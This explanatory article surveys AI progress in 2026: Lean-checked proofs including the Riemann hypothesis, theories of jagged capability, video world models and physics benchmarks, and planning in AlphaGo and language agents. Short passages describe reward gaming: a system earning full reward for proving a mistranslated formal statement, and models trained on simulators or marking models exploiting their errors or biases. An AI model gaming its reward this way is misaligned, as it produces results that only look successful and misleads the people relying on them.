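This check remains fast even for enormous proofs. In November 2026 an independent checker called nanoda checked a 17-million-line proof in about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Writing formal proofs used to be the slow part. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers in that field may have put few of their theorems into Lean because of a very high "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by that of the human one. AI has made the writing much faster. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11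 days. That is about 100,000 lines per page, partly because a complete formal proof must also contain the earlier results that a human author can cite.

Lean helps with search as well as training. A system can try one step, read which goals remain or what error Lean reports, and go back if the route looks hopeless. It can use a lot of computing power on one hard problem this way without changing any weights, and developers can later train on the proofs it finds. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined search with reinforcement learning in Lean. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Nature published the paper on it in November 2025, according to the milestones list on Lean's website.

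Teams of agents extend the search by dividing a proof into lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a larger one. Once Lean has verified a lemma, every other agent can use it without trusting the agent that wrote it. People were already using Lean this way. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians most like that it lets them work with people they have never met.

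Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a system can earn the full reward for a valid proof that leaves the original problem unsolved. This risk matters most when thousands of problems are translated automatically and no expert has read the translations.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Lean alone cannot explain AI's strength in mathematics. The gold medals that Hassabis likes to cite came in July 2025, when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean, and people marked them, so models had learned to write rigorous arguments without formal software checking each line.

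AI systems soon went from solving contest problems to contributing to research. By January 2026 the AI system AxiomProver had solved 8 of 12 problems during the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and people working with AI had proved some open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Lean's list. On 20 May, the day after Hassabis spoke at I/O, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model.

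On 8 September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, in finite time. The company's mathematicians directed the 10,000 agents that found the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Lean confirmed the result. The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If every agent ran throughout, the total was about 100 years of agent time.

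A month later, each result took far less computing. On 6 October OpenAI published work on hundreds of open problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of its chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases.

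A 6% success rate would be useless in most jobs because someone would have to inspect all the failures. An automatic check makes it valuable by discarding the failures with almost no effort. But only 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

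On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros that affect this spacing lie on a single line. One of OpenAI's October papers had shown, also with a Lean proof, that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip where they could be. Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis for related functions.

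The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Separately from the certification, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

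Forecasters had not expected this so soon. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that a proof would come in the 2040s, and a week before the result its estimate was around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The result also weakens the suspicion that AI had solved only famous problems that happened to suit it, since people had named this one in advance as a test.

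### What people contributed

Alpöge supplied much of the strategy. In the letter Mowshowitz quotes, he says he planned to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the analogous situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline starts on 6 October with one of OpenAI's newly published results and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. Without a specialist to choose the approach, Claude might have taken longer or failed, and one case is not enough to tell which.

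OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. But mathematicians had posed the problems and judged them worth solving, and whether AI can do that is a separate question from whether it can prove things. Volunteers had also spent years adding definitions and lemmas to Mathlib, which made later proofs easier to write.

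People are still working out what the Riemann proof means. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove in readable form. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rewarding a model only for correctness does not favor short or clear proofs, which may partly explain why the first version was so long.

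### Why other abilities do not follow automatically

Each part of the training loop depends on conditions that are rare outside mathematics and programming. The table compares proof with two tasks closer to the weaknesses Hassabis describes.

| | Proving a theorem in Lean | Doing housework with a robot | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | A program accepts or rejects the proof | A person or a camera has to judge whether the room is clean | Profit is easy to count, but also depends on rivals, prices and luck |
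| Recorded data | Centuries of written mathematics and a large library of checked proofs | Few recordings of the movements and forces involved | Mostly private records, which seldom show what another decision would have led to |
| Wait for feedback | Seconds to hours | Minutes per attempt, with possible damage | Months or years |

In the formula, a poor check gives the wrong rewards, so the weights move towards attempts that only look successful. With little recorded data to learn from, a model may never succeed, in which case its weights don't change. Slow feedback limits the number of attempts. A developer can run eight attempts at a theorem in parallel, but nobody can repeat a company's year eight times. Even if they could, one annual profit figure would give the same multiplier to thousands of good and bad decisions.

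Developers can work around some of this. A robot can practise in a simulator, and a second model can mark essays or business plans against a list of criteria. These substitutes give fast, cheap feedback, but they are less exact than Lean. A model trained on them may learn to exploit the simulator's errors or the marking model's biases, so they are most useful where people can occasionally check them against real results.

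Some gaps on Hassabis's lists have causes other than the lack of a good check. A program can easily test whether a model remembers a fact from last week, yet GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Its weights stay fixed during use, and more training with better rewards would not change that.

### Training effort as a limited budget

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It treats training as a limited budget of changes to the weights. At each step, an ability's share of the effort is how strongly the change affects that ability, divided by the total effect across all abilities. The paper defines jaggedness as the variance of the abilities' gains, and proves that when a few abilities keep receiving most of the effort, the gains must be uneven, apart from small errors.

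Their account of neglected abilities fits mathematical proof well. Suppose a large part of the training objective rewards short-term prediction and a small part, with weight ε, rewards long-term behaviour. An ability that gains δ per step from the large part and M from the small one improves by at most about δ + εM. If δ is 0.02, ε is 0.01 and M is 1, the ability improves by at most about 0.03 per step, compared with 1 if developers trained it directly at full weight. On this view, long-term planning could be weak simply because little of the training rewards it.

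The theorem adds less than it seems to, because Shu and Wei assume that an ability's gain is roughly proportional to its share of the effort, and uneven gains follow almost immediately from that assumption. The idea of a budget also depends partly on how they define the shares. If a change to the weights improves algebra and physics equally, each gets a share of one half, as if the effort had been divided between them, even though improving one took nothing away from the other. Shu and Wei do allow for such overlap with a separate measure of "coupling", which is positive when training one ability helps another and negative when it harms the other.

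The paper is mainly theoretical, but it makes two testable predictions. Larger models trained on the same narrow objective should improve broadly but stay uneven, and adding rewards for planning or consistency should make those abilities develop faster. The first prediction resembles Gans's conclusion about scale. To test the second, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the extra rewards.

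### Experiments on small networks

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports controlled experiments of this kind on networks with about 40,000 weights. The networks learned an invented game in which each round shows a board with four blocks placed in five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board, and the network has to predict those odds.

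The networks learned little beyond what the game required. Before training, a simple statistical method could recover the slot 1 total from their internal state on 26–37% of boards. After training, it could do so on 97–98%. For the four irrelevant slots, the rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another version of the game that needed all five totals, the same method recovered each of them on 88–95% of boards. This supports the view that training develops the abilities it rewards, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

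Even the ability that the game rewarded was unreliable in some cases. The average error was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences of boards the predicted odds were wrong by up to 0.25, worse than a method that ignored past boards. Three later networks misread 473 boards, 433 of which had slot 1 totals close to a cut-off between low, middling and high.

Tsiokos also tested exact feedback. The networks normally learned from whichever board came next, a noisy guide to the odds. When they received the exact odds instead, the number of misread boards fell from 58 to 2 in one network and from 328 to 1 in another, but rose from 87 to 149 in the third. Exact feedback can evidently help a lot, but it is not enough on its own. In a separate experiment, networks had learned to calculate the totals but did not use them for prediction. Connecting the two parts cut misreadings from 331 to 117, from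 725 to 43 and from 637 to 39, with the same training data.

These results are evidence against explaining jaggedness only by missing data or rewards. A network can have the right information and still fail because it does not use it, or because the information is in a form that is hard to use. Tsiokos used one family of games and three networks per condition. No one has tested whether large language models fail for the same reasons.

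### Does skill at mathematics transfer?

Skill in one area of mathematics clearly transfers well to others. OpenAI's October results cover most of the subject's broad areas, and only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases. Skill at programming also carries over to proof, since a proof in Lean is a program. The general factor in benchmark scores is weaker evidence of transfer. It cannot show that mathematics caused the gains on other benchmarks, because developers improve pretraining and add other kinds of training at the same time.

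Mathematics improved greatly from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but memory storage and speed did not improve at all, which shows how limited transfer between skills can be. Experiments by Tsiokos show that training on one task can even damage another skill. Three networks that calculated totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases got only 393, 5 and 518 right after a single update aimed at prediction. In a related experiment, training continued to reward correct totals as well, and the networks kept almost all of their accuracy. Developers may therefore be able to add new skills without losing old ones if they keep training both.

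The Riemann proof has not settled how far AI's strength in mathematics will extend to other tasks. Williams thinks AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz. Both could be right, because nobody can quickly test a wedding plan. Yudkowsky's larger concern is that AI research is partly testable. If models become much better at it, they could help find the methods still missing for planning or memory, even if mathematical skill never transfers directly to those abilities.

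## Understanding the physical world

Physical understanding has no automatic check like the one that made AI strong at mathematical proof. When Hassabis says AI does not understand the physical world, he means that its predictions of how objects move, whether they persist out of sight and how they respond to an action are not reliable enough to act on. People make such predictions without thinking about physics, as when a waiter carries a full tray, but a chatbot that can recite Newton's laws may still be unable to make them.

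Hassabis thinks AGI needs an understanding of the physical world, mainly because text leaves much of it out. On the DeepMind podcast, which Versolexis transcribed, he names smells and the angles of a robot's motors as things people find hard to put into words. A robot would need such knowledge, and so would an assistant built into glasses that its owner wears all day. He told Albergotti that AI might "get around" the planning in pictures he imagined at I/O, but that such planning was "almost certainly going to be needed".

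Hassabis held this view long before the current models existed. The Decoder quotes him as writing that world models had "always been the plan" for reaching AGI, and traces the idea to his work at 17 on simulation games such as Theme Park. But models have already learned more from text than he expected. One explanation he gives, in McDowell's transcript, is that language is "more grounded than linguists probably thought". He could still be underestimating how much models can learn from text.

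### How a world model works

A world model takes in observations and an action and predicts the next observation. In symbols, it estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at time t, such as a camera image, and aₜ is the action at that moment, such as moving a gripper two centimetres to the left. The model gives probabilities because the same push can have several results. During training it predicts each next image in a recording, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the image that really followed more probable. Nobody has to label anything, since the recording already contains the answer.

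To look further ahead, the model treats its own prediction as the newest observation, adds another action and predicts again, so small errors build up. Genie 3, DeepMind's current world model in May 2026, produces 24 images a second, according to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, so one minute takes 1,440 predictions. If each image had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a visible mistake, only 24% of one-minute simulations would be free of mistakes. For 90% to be free of mistakes, the model could make no more than one mistake in about 13,700 images.

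In practice, one error makes others more likely because a wrong image becomes part of the input for later ones. A cup that vanishes by mistake, for example, tends to stay gone. A robot can limit these errors by predicting a second or two ahead, acting, and then looking through its camera again, but a simulated world has no camera images of reality to correct it.

The action in the formula matters because most video shows events without recording what anyone did to cause them. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) argues that a model that only watches cannot see the effects of its own interventions, as a child playing with toys can. It therefore has great difficulty telling causes from correlations. Recordings that include the actions would help, but they are much scarcer than ordinary video.

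### Predicting pixels or predicting summaries

Google's models predict the images themselves. Veo produces a clip from a description, so the user's text replaces the action and nobody can intervene once the clip has started. Google presented Gemini Omni at I/O as a consumer tool for altering real videos, but Hassabis also sees it as a step towards models that understand the world. Genie comes closest to the formula, because a person or an AI agent moves through the scene while the model generates it.

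Genie has improved unevenly. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2 could in theory run for up to 60 seconds but often went wrong much sooner, while Genie 3 ran for several minutes before visible errors appeared. On 27 October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics in *Genie 4*. It uses Gemini Omni for realistic appearance and behaviour, and other Gemini models to predict what should happen next. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, limits continuous interaction to around a minute, less than Genie 3's several minutes, and warns that object permanence can "drift over time", especially in longer simulations.

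DeepMind wants Genie's worlds partly for training agents. Google DeepMind (2024) described a shortage of varied environments as the traditional bottleneck for embodied agents. On the podcast, Hassabis described a loop in which SIMA, an agent that follows spoken instructions in video games, attempts tasks in a world that Genie generates as it acts. Genie could then supply millions of tasks of increasing difficulty. Hassabis also made the bolder claim that "if you can generate it, then in a sense you must have understood".

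Yann LeCun, whose doubts about language models Hassabis rejects, favours a different design. A camera facing a tree in the wind records thousands of moving leaves that nobody can predict and few people need to. LeCun argues that a model should ignore such detail and predict an internal summary of the scene. V-JEPA, which he and colleagues developed at Meta, hides part of a video and predicts a summary of the hidden part from the visible part:

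error = ‖P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part)‖

The encoder E turns video into a list of numbers, the predictor P estimates the numbers for the hidden part, and a second encoder, E′, supplies the correct numbers. If training could adjust E and E′ freely, both might learn to output the same numbers for every video, which would reduce the error to zero but make the numbers useless. V-JEPA avoids this by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E that training does not adjust directly. A newer variant called SALT uses a frozen E′, according to *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026).

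A pixel model uses computation to predict details such as leaves, but anyone can watch its output and spot a ball passing through a wall. A summary model can skip those details, but its output is a list of numbers, so researchers need indirect tests to learn what it has predicted.

### Physics in generated video

Physics-IQ, the benchmark from Motamed's paper, compares generated videos with film of real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck. Its makers filmed 66 experiments twice each from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second clips. The model receives a description and the image at the three-second mark, and must generate the remaining five seconds. Four measures compare its video with the film: where things move, when they move, how much they move and how closely the pixels match. Two takes of a real experiment differ slightly, so the benchmark divides each measure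 by the match between the takes. A score of 100 means the generated video resembles the film as closely as a second real take does.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of this benchmark's 198 descriptions were unclear or wrong, and that 59 videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these faults, they tested six models, which scored from 25.3 to 34.8. xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest.

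Other factors can greatly affect the score, as the results for OpenAI's Sora 2, one of the six, show. With the original descriptions, it scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but only 15.7 in April 2026. The improved descriptions raised the April score to 26.5, largely because the new wording stopped it from moving the camera. A video also loses marks for differing from the film, even if it obeys the laws of physics.

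*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) avoids that problem by measuring whether a video obeys a physical law. Suppose a ball leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ. Without air resistance, it rises to a height H = v² sin²θ / 2g and lands at a distance R = v² sin 2θ / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Speed and gravity cancel out in the ratio H/R = (tan θ)/4, which is one quarter at 45 degrees. A program can therefore measure both lengths in pixels and check the ratio without a reference video.

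The program turns most errors into marks with the formula 1/(1 + |e|/a), where e is the error and a is a tolerance. For a test of how a pendulum's length affects its swing, the tolerance is 0.20, so a video that is 20% off gets half marks. An AI model also rates whether the objects stay visible and continuous. That rating makes up 15% of the total, and the physics mark counts only if the rating is at least 80 out of 100.

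The October 2026 test had 40 tasks, and eight models each made four videos per task. The table lists seven of the tasks.

| Task | Correct behaviour | Best score | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | Water settles at the same height in each | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Two pendulums with different weights | They swing in the same time | 80.4 | 53.1 |
| Light hitting a mirror | The ray leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96.2 | 33.7 |
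| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of the time | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Collision of equal masses | Total momentum stays the same | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Floating ice melts | The water level stays the same | 95.6 | 14.3 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | The stone sinks and the level falls | 15.0 | 3.5 |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest overall score, 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89, and no other model reached 43. The most telling result came from the free-fall videos, which all passed the check for visual continuity but had an average score below 27. The balls fell smoothly but at the wrong rate. Hassabis had described the same defect in December 2025, when he said generated physics looked realistic to a casual observer but was not accurate enough for robotics. DeepMind was then using game engines to build its own tests, with balls rolling down tracks. His argument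 that generating a scene shows understanding is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least when people judge the scene only by how it looks.

Seedance's two results for melting ice suggest that it may have learned what melting ice usually looks like without learning the principle behind it. Floating ice displaces its own weight in water, so the water level stays the same when it melts. If a stone is frozen into the ice, the level drops, because the stone sinks once it is free and then displaces only its own volume. Seedance scored 95.6 without the stone and 15.0 with it, and all 15 points came from visual continuity. With four videos per task, though, other explanations are possible.

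Gao and colleagues checked their measuring program on animations with correct physics, where it gave an average of 97.5. It is less reliable on generated videos. When it ranked two videos of the same task, it agreed with a human judge on 52% of pairs, while two human judges agreed on 57%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 58 and 100 is large. Neither this test nor the revised Physics-IQ included a Google model, so neither provides direct evidence about Veo, Gemini Omni or Genie 4.

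### Hidden objects and impossible events

Psychologists study infants by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they stare. IntPhys, an older test, applies the idea to AI with pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. A model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2% and Cosmos-Predict1, a generator from the chip maker Nvidia, scored 85.4%. Each figure is the best of several runs, and chance is 50%.

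Those scores fell when the scenes were more realistic. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) added moving cameras and complex backgrounds, and tested four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Most models performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. The hidden part of the test has 344 videos, and Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers private so that developers cannot train on them.

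Several studies from 2026 use a probe instead of prediction error. A probe is a small program that learns to tell possible from impossible videos using only the numbers inside a larger model. If it succeeds, the larger model contains the information needed to tell them apart, but may not use it. The small networks in Tsiokos's experiments, for example, contained information that they did not use.

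Probes do not settle whether it is better to predict pixels or summaries. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2 for every model tested, with video generators about level with V-JEPA and similar encoders. Generators did slightly better on solidity, and encoders on whether objects keep their properties. A probe of the compressed video that modern generators work on stayed at chance, so the physical information must come from the generators' own processing.

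Another comparison favours V-JEPA 2, but only with some probes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 78% with a probe that follows changes over time, against 43% for the generator LTX-Video. With the simplest probe, LTX-Video led by 49% to 41%. VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, scored 76% with the probe that follows time, so predicting pixels does not seem to be the obstacle. All of these scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only 51 items and that V-JEPA 2 beat VideoMAE by one. The scoring was evidently stricter than one guess per video, since V-JEPA 2 fell to 18% when it saw only one image, so these figures are not comparable with the 55–68% above.

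The latest result, from November 2026, is no better. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* reports that a simple probe of V-JEPA 2 separated possible from impossible events about 58% of the time. The same kind of probe identified which of four visual appearances a clip had about 98% of the time. These figures shouldn't be treated as amounts of knowledge on one scale, according to the paper, but appearance was clearly far easier to detect from the model than whether an event was possible.

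V-JEPA's training may contribute to its trouble with hidden objects. It masks the same region for the whole clip, because shorter masks make training too easy and reduce accuracy on other tasks. The model therefore gets little practice at remembering what was in a region a moment ago, which it would need to do when real objects disappear and come back. Object permanence also ranked lowest in the August 2026 capability profiles of language models.

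Models that answer questions about video have a related weakness. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 3,300 questions that require numerical answers about physical scenes. The models often gave plausible answers with the wrong numbers, and relied more on facts memorised in pretraining than on the video. A model might, for example, give a typical speed for a car instead of working out the speed of the car in the video. Meta's MVPBench guards against such shortcuts by pairing almost identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, so a model that relies on a memorised fact will answer both the same way and get one wrong.

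### The planetary orbit experiment

In 2025 Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the underlying law. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet. Newton's law gives that force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had already learned this law from the paths, it should have needed few examples to predict the forces correctly.

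The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's output. The program produced a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts for continuing orbits.

The experiment has a historical parallel. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict where it will be. But Kepler's description doesn't cover a falling apple or the path of a rocket. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on familiar cases doesn't prove understanding, so a video generator that makes convincing waves may not understand how water moves.

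The experiment does not show that neural networks are unable to learn physical laws. Its model was small by current standards, was trained only on orbits, and did not need to calculate forces until the end. A model also trained on the motion of apples and rockets might learn a single law if that predicted them better than many shortcuts. Recovering Newton's law is also a much higher standard than everyday physical understanding. People caught balls for thousands of years before anyone wrote the law down, so the experiment is at least as relevant to Hassabis's demand for original theories as to his demand for physical sense.

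### Robots and cars

When a model controls a robot, its bad predictions quickly become obvious because the robot drops things. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on less than 62 hours of robot video, then used it to control arms in two laboratories where it had no training. Meta reported success rates of 65–80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is impressive for so little data but still far from useful in a kitchen. At 80% per object, a robot clearing ten objects from a table would finish without a failure about 11% of the time, though it could try again after failing.

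That year, the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in real homes that were absent from its training data. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms but often made mistakes. Both results are more than a year old. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called weak generalisation the biggest bottleneck for AI in robots, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). His admission is fairly credible because he sells robots, although his company is also developing models meant to solve the problem.

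Many developers hope world models will help. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes them as the next frontier for computer scientists who find language models too limited. CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt* (2026) explains that the aim is for machines to anticipate changes around them and decide how to respond. In a DeepMind experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4, which generates video of the robot carrying them out. This could produce unlimited practice material, but the videos are not yet evidence that a real robot can do the task, since a generator may show a gripper holding a glass that would have slipped.

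Driving is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI cannot handle the physical world. Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers without a human driver in several American cities. Its cars have to predict how other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move, and they act on those predictions many times a second. But driving is narrower than housework. Roads have markings and rules, Waymo maps its service areas in advance, and a car mainly has to avoid objects rather than handle them as a household robot must.

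Waymo also uses generated scenes. In February 2026 it adapted Genie 3 into the Waymo World Model for driving simulation, according to *Genie (world model)*. Hassabis said in May that Waymo was testing models that would give its cars a kind of "imagination" for dangerous or unpredictable situations. Simulation lets engineers test responses to rare accidents without waiting for them to happen, but errors in the simulation could carry over to the car. Falling distance grows with the square of time, and most video generators get this wrong. Braking distance follows a similar rule, growing roughly with the square of speed. Waymo can check its simulations against a large stock of real recordings, which a maker of household robots usually doesn't have.

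### Whether AGI needs physical skill

People who are paralysed do not lose their intelligence, so it seems odd to deny that a machine is generally intelligent because it cannot fold a towel. This is a reason to prefer Hassabis's July definition of AGI to the Davos one, which added physical skill. Physical skill depends on motors, batteries and touch sensors as well as on intelligence, and a forecast for AGI should not depend on progress in that hardware.

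The paralysis example shows only that physical skill is unnecessary. Someone who cannot move can still see that a shelf is overloaded, follow an operation on a screen or tell an assistant how to change a tyre. Engineering, surgery and laboratory science all involve such judgements. Hassabis's standard of every human cognitive capability includes them, as would a lower standard based on what an ordinary adult can understand.

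A more radical objection is that AI may not need intuitive physics of its own, because it can reach the same results by other means. A language model can write a program that calculates a falling ball's position exactly, which most people cannot do by eye, and it can use an engineer's simulation software. This works well for bridges and satellites, where someone has already measured the relevant quantities. In an untidy kitchen, the system must first identify the objects, estimate how heavy and slippery each one is, and consider what might be hidden behind them. Simulation software cannot correct a wrong description of the scene, and the results from QuantiPhy suggest that models often rely on memory for that description.

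Hassabis admits that models learned much more about the world from text than he expected, which still supports the objectors' case. Ever larger models might learn most of the rest from text, images and tools. He could then be right that AGI needs to understand the physical world, but wrong that this requires a separate breakthrough in world models.

### The gap in May and in December 2026

When Hassabis spoke at I/O, test results supported him. Six video generators had just scored between 25 and 35 on the corrected Physics-IQ, and probes of video models scored 55–68% on IntPhys 2, on which people score almost perfectly. Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for a few minutes, and Waymo had begun to use a version of it.

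Seven months later, video generators were better at physics. Two 2025 models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, were in both video tests. In October they scored 36 and 32, about 20 points below the 2026 models Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. The rise in the best score from 35 to 58 is not evidence of progress by itself, because the two tests use different scales. Even the 2026 models did badly on falls and collisions. Genie 4 had added sound and more realistic movement, but not longer sessions or reliable object permanence. V-JEPA 2 was still only slightly better than chance at recognising impossible events, and robots still generalised poorly to unfamiliar places. Hassabis's description was therefore still accurate in December. AI had clearly improved at showing how the physical world looks, but had made much less progress with objects that are out of view or being handled by a robot.

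## Planning over long periods

Hassabis gives the example of a student who takes a degree to get a better job years later. The student needs foresight to choose a degree with that job in mind, and endurance to get through four years of lectures and exams without losing track of what is due. The student also needs hierarchical planning to connect the career to this year's exams and tonight's reading, and to change the reading list or, if necessary, the career after failing an exam.

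A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A program that transcribes 10,000 pages has endurance but makes no plans. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate three moves later has foresight, even if the plan takes only a minute. According to TeamDay's summary, Hassabis complained in Davos that AI systems can plan over only one time scale, which is a complaint about hierarchical planning. Most tests of long tasks measure endurance, so the best-known evidence of AI's progress concerns the ability that matters least in his example.

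### How AlphaGo looked ahead

AlphaGo planned ahead very well within a single game of Go. According to The AI Corner, it simulated tens of thousands of moves and scored the resulting positions before choosing a move. Hassabis says simulation is useful because a system can "try out many things in theory and then select the best path".

A Go player usually has about 250 legal moves, so looking just ten moves ahead in full would mean examining around 10²⁴ sequences. Two neural networks made the search manageable. One suggested which moves a strong player might try. The other estimated who was likely to win from a given position, so AlphaGo did not have to play every line to the end. At each position, the search followed the move with the highest value of:

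Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the score the first network gives the move, and n is the number of times it has been tried. N is the number of simulations across all moves at that position, and c sets how readily the search explores moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 16 simulations.

| Move | Average result (Q) | Preference (P) | Tries (n) | Exploration bonus | Total |
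|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst average, because a single try is weak evidence. If that simulation also gives 0.40, C's total falls to 0.67 and the search tries B. When the search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

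This method needs a model of the rules, because the program must know exactly which position follows each imagined move. In Go, the program can work this out from the rules instantly and without error, so its prediction of the fiftieth position is as reliable as its prediction of the first. Nobody can write such a model for a student's next ten years. The AI Corner makes the same point about economics, weather and supply chains, where a hand-written simulator would need a complete mathematical model that does not exist. Hassabis hopes AI can learn simulators from data instead. DeepMind's MuZero did so for Go, chess and Atari games in 2019, but it could practise on millions of games, each with a clear result. AlphaGo also planned only in single moves, with no subgoals such as securing a corner.

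### How language agents plan

Language agents rarely search like AlphaGo, because most of their tasks have no exact rules to simulate. Instead, they work in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record so far, writes its next step, uses a tool such as a code editor, reads the result and starts again.

Developers add several aids to this loop. Suppose a company asks an agent to add a payment page to its website. The agent first reads the existing code and writes a plan, which a person may approve. It turns the plan into a task list and ticks off each item it finishes. It may hand one item, such as the refund form, to a helper agent that starts with fresh instructions and returns only the finished result. After each change, the agent runs the website's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error and tries a repair. If several repairs fail, it can go back to a saved version and choose another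 approach.

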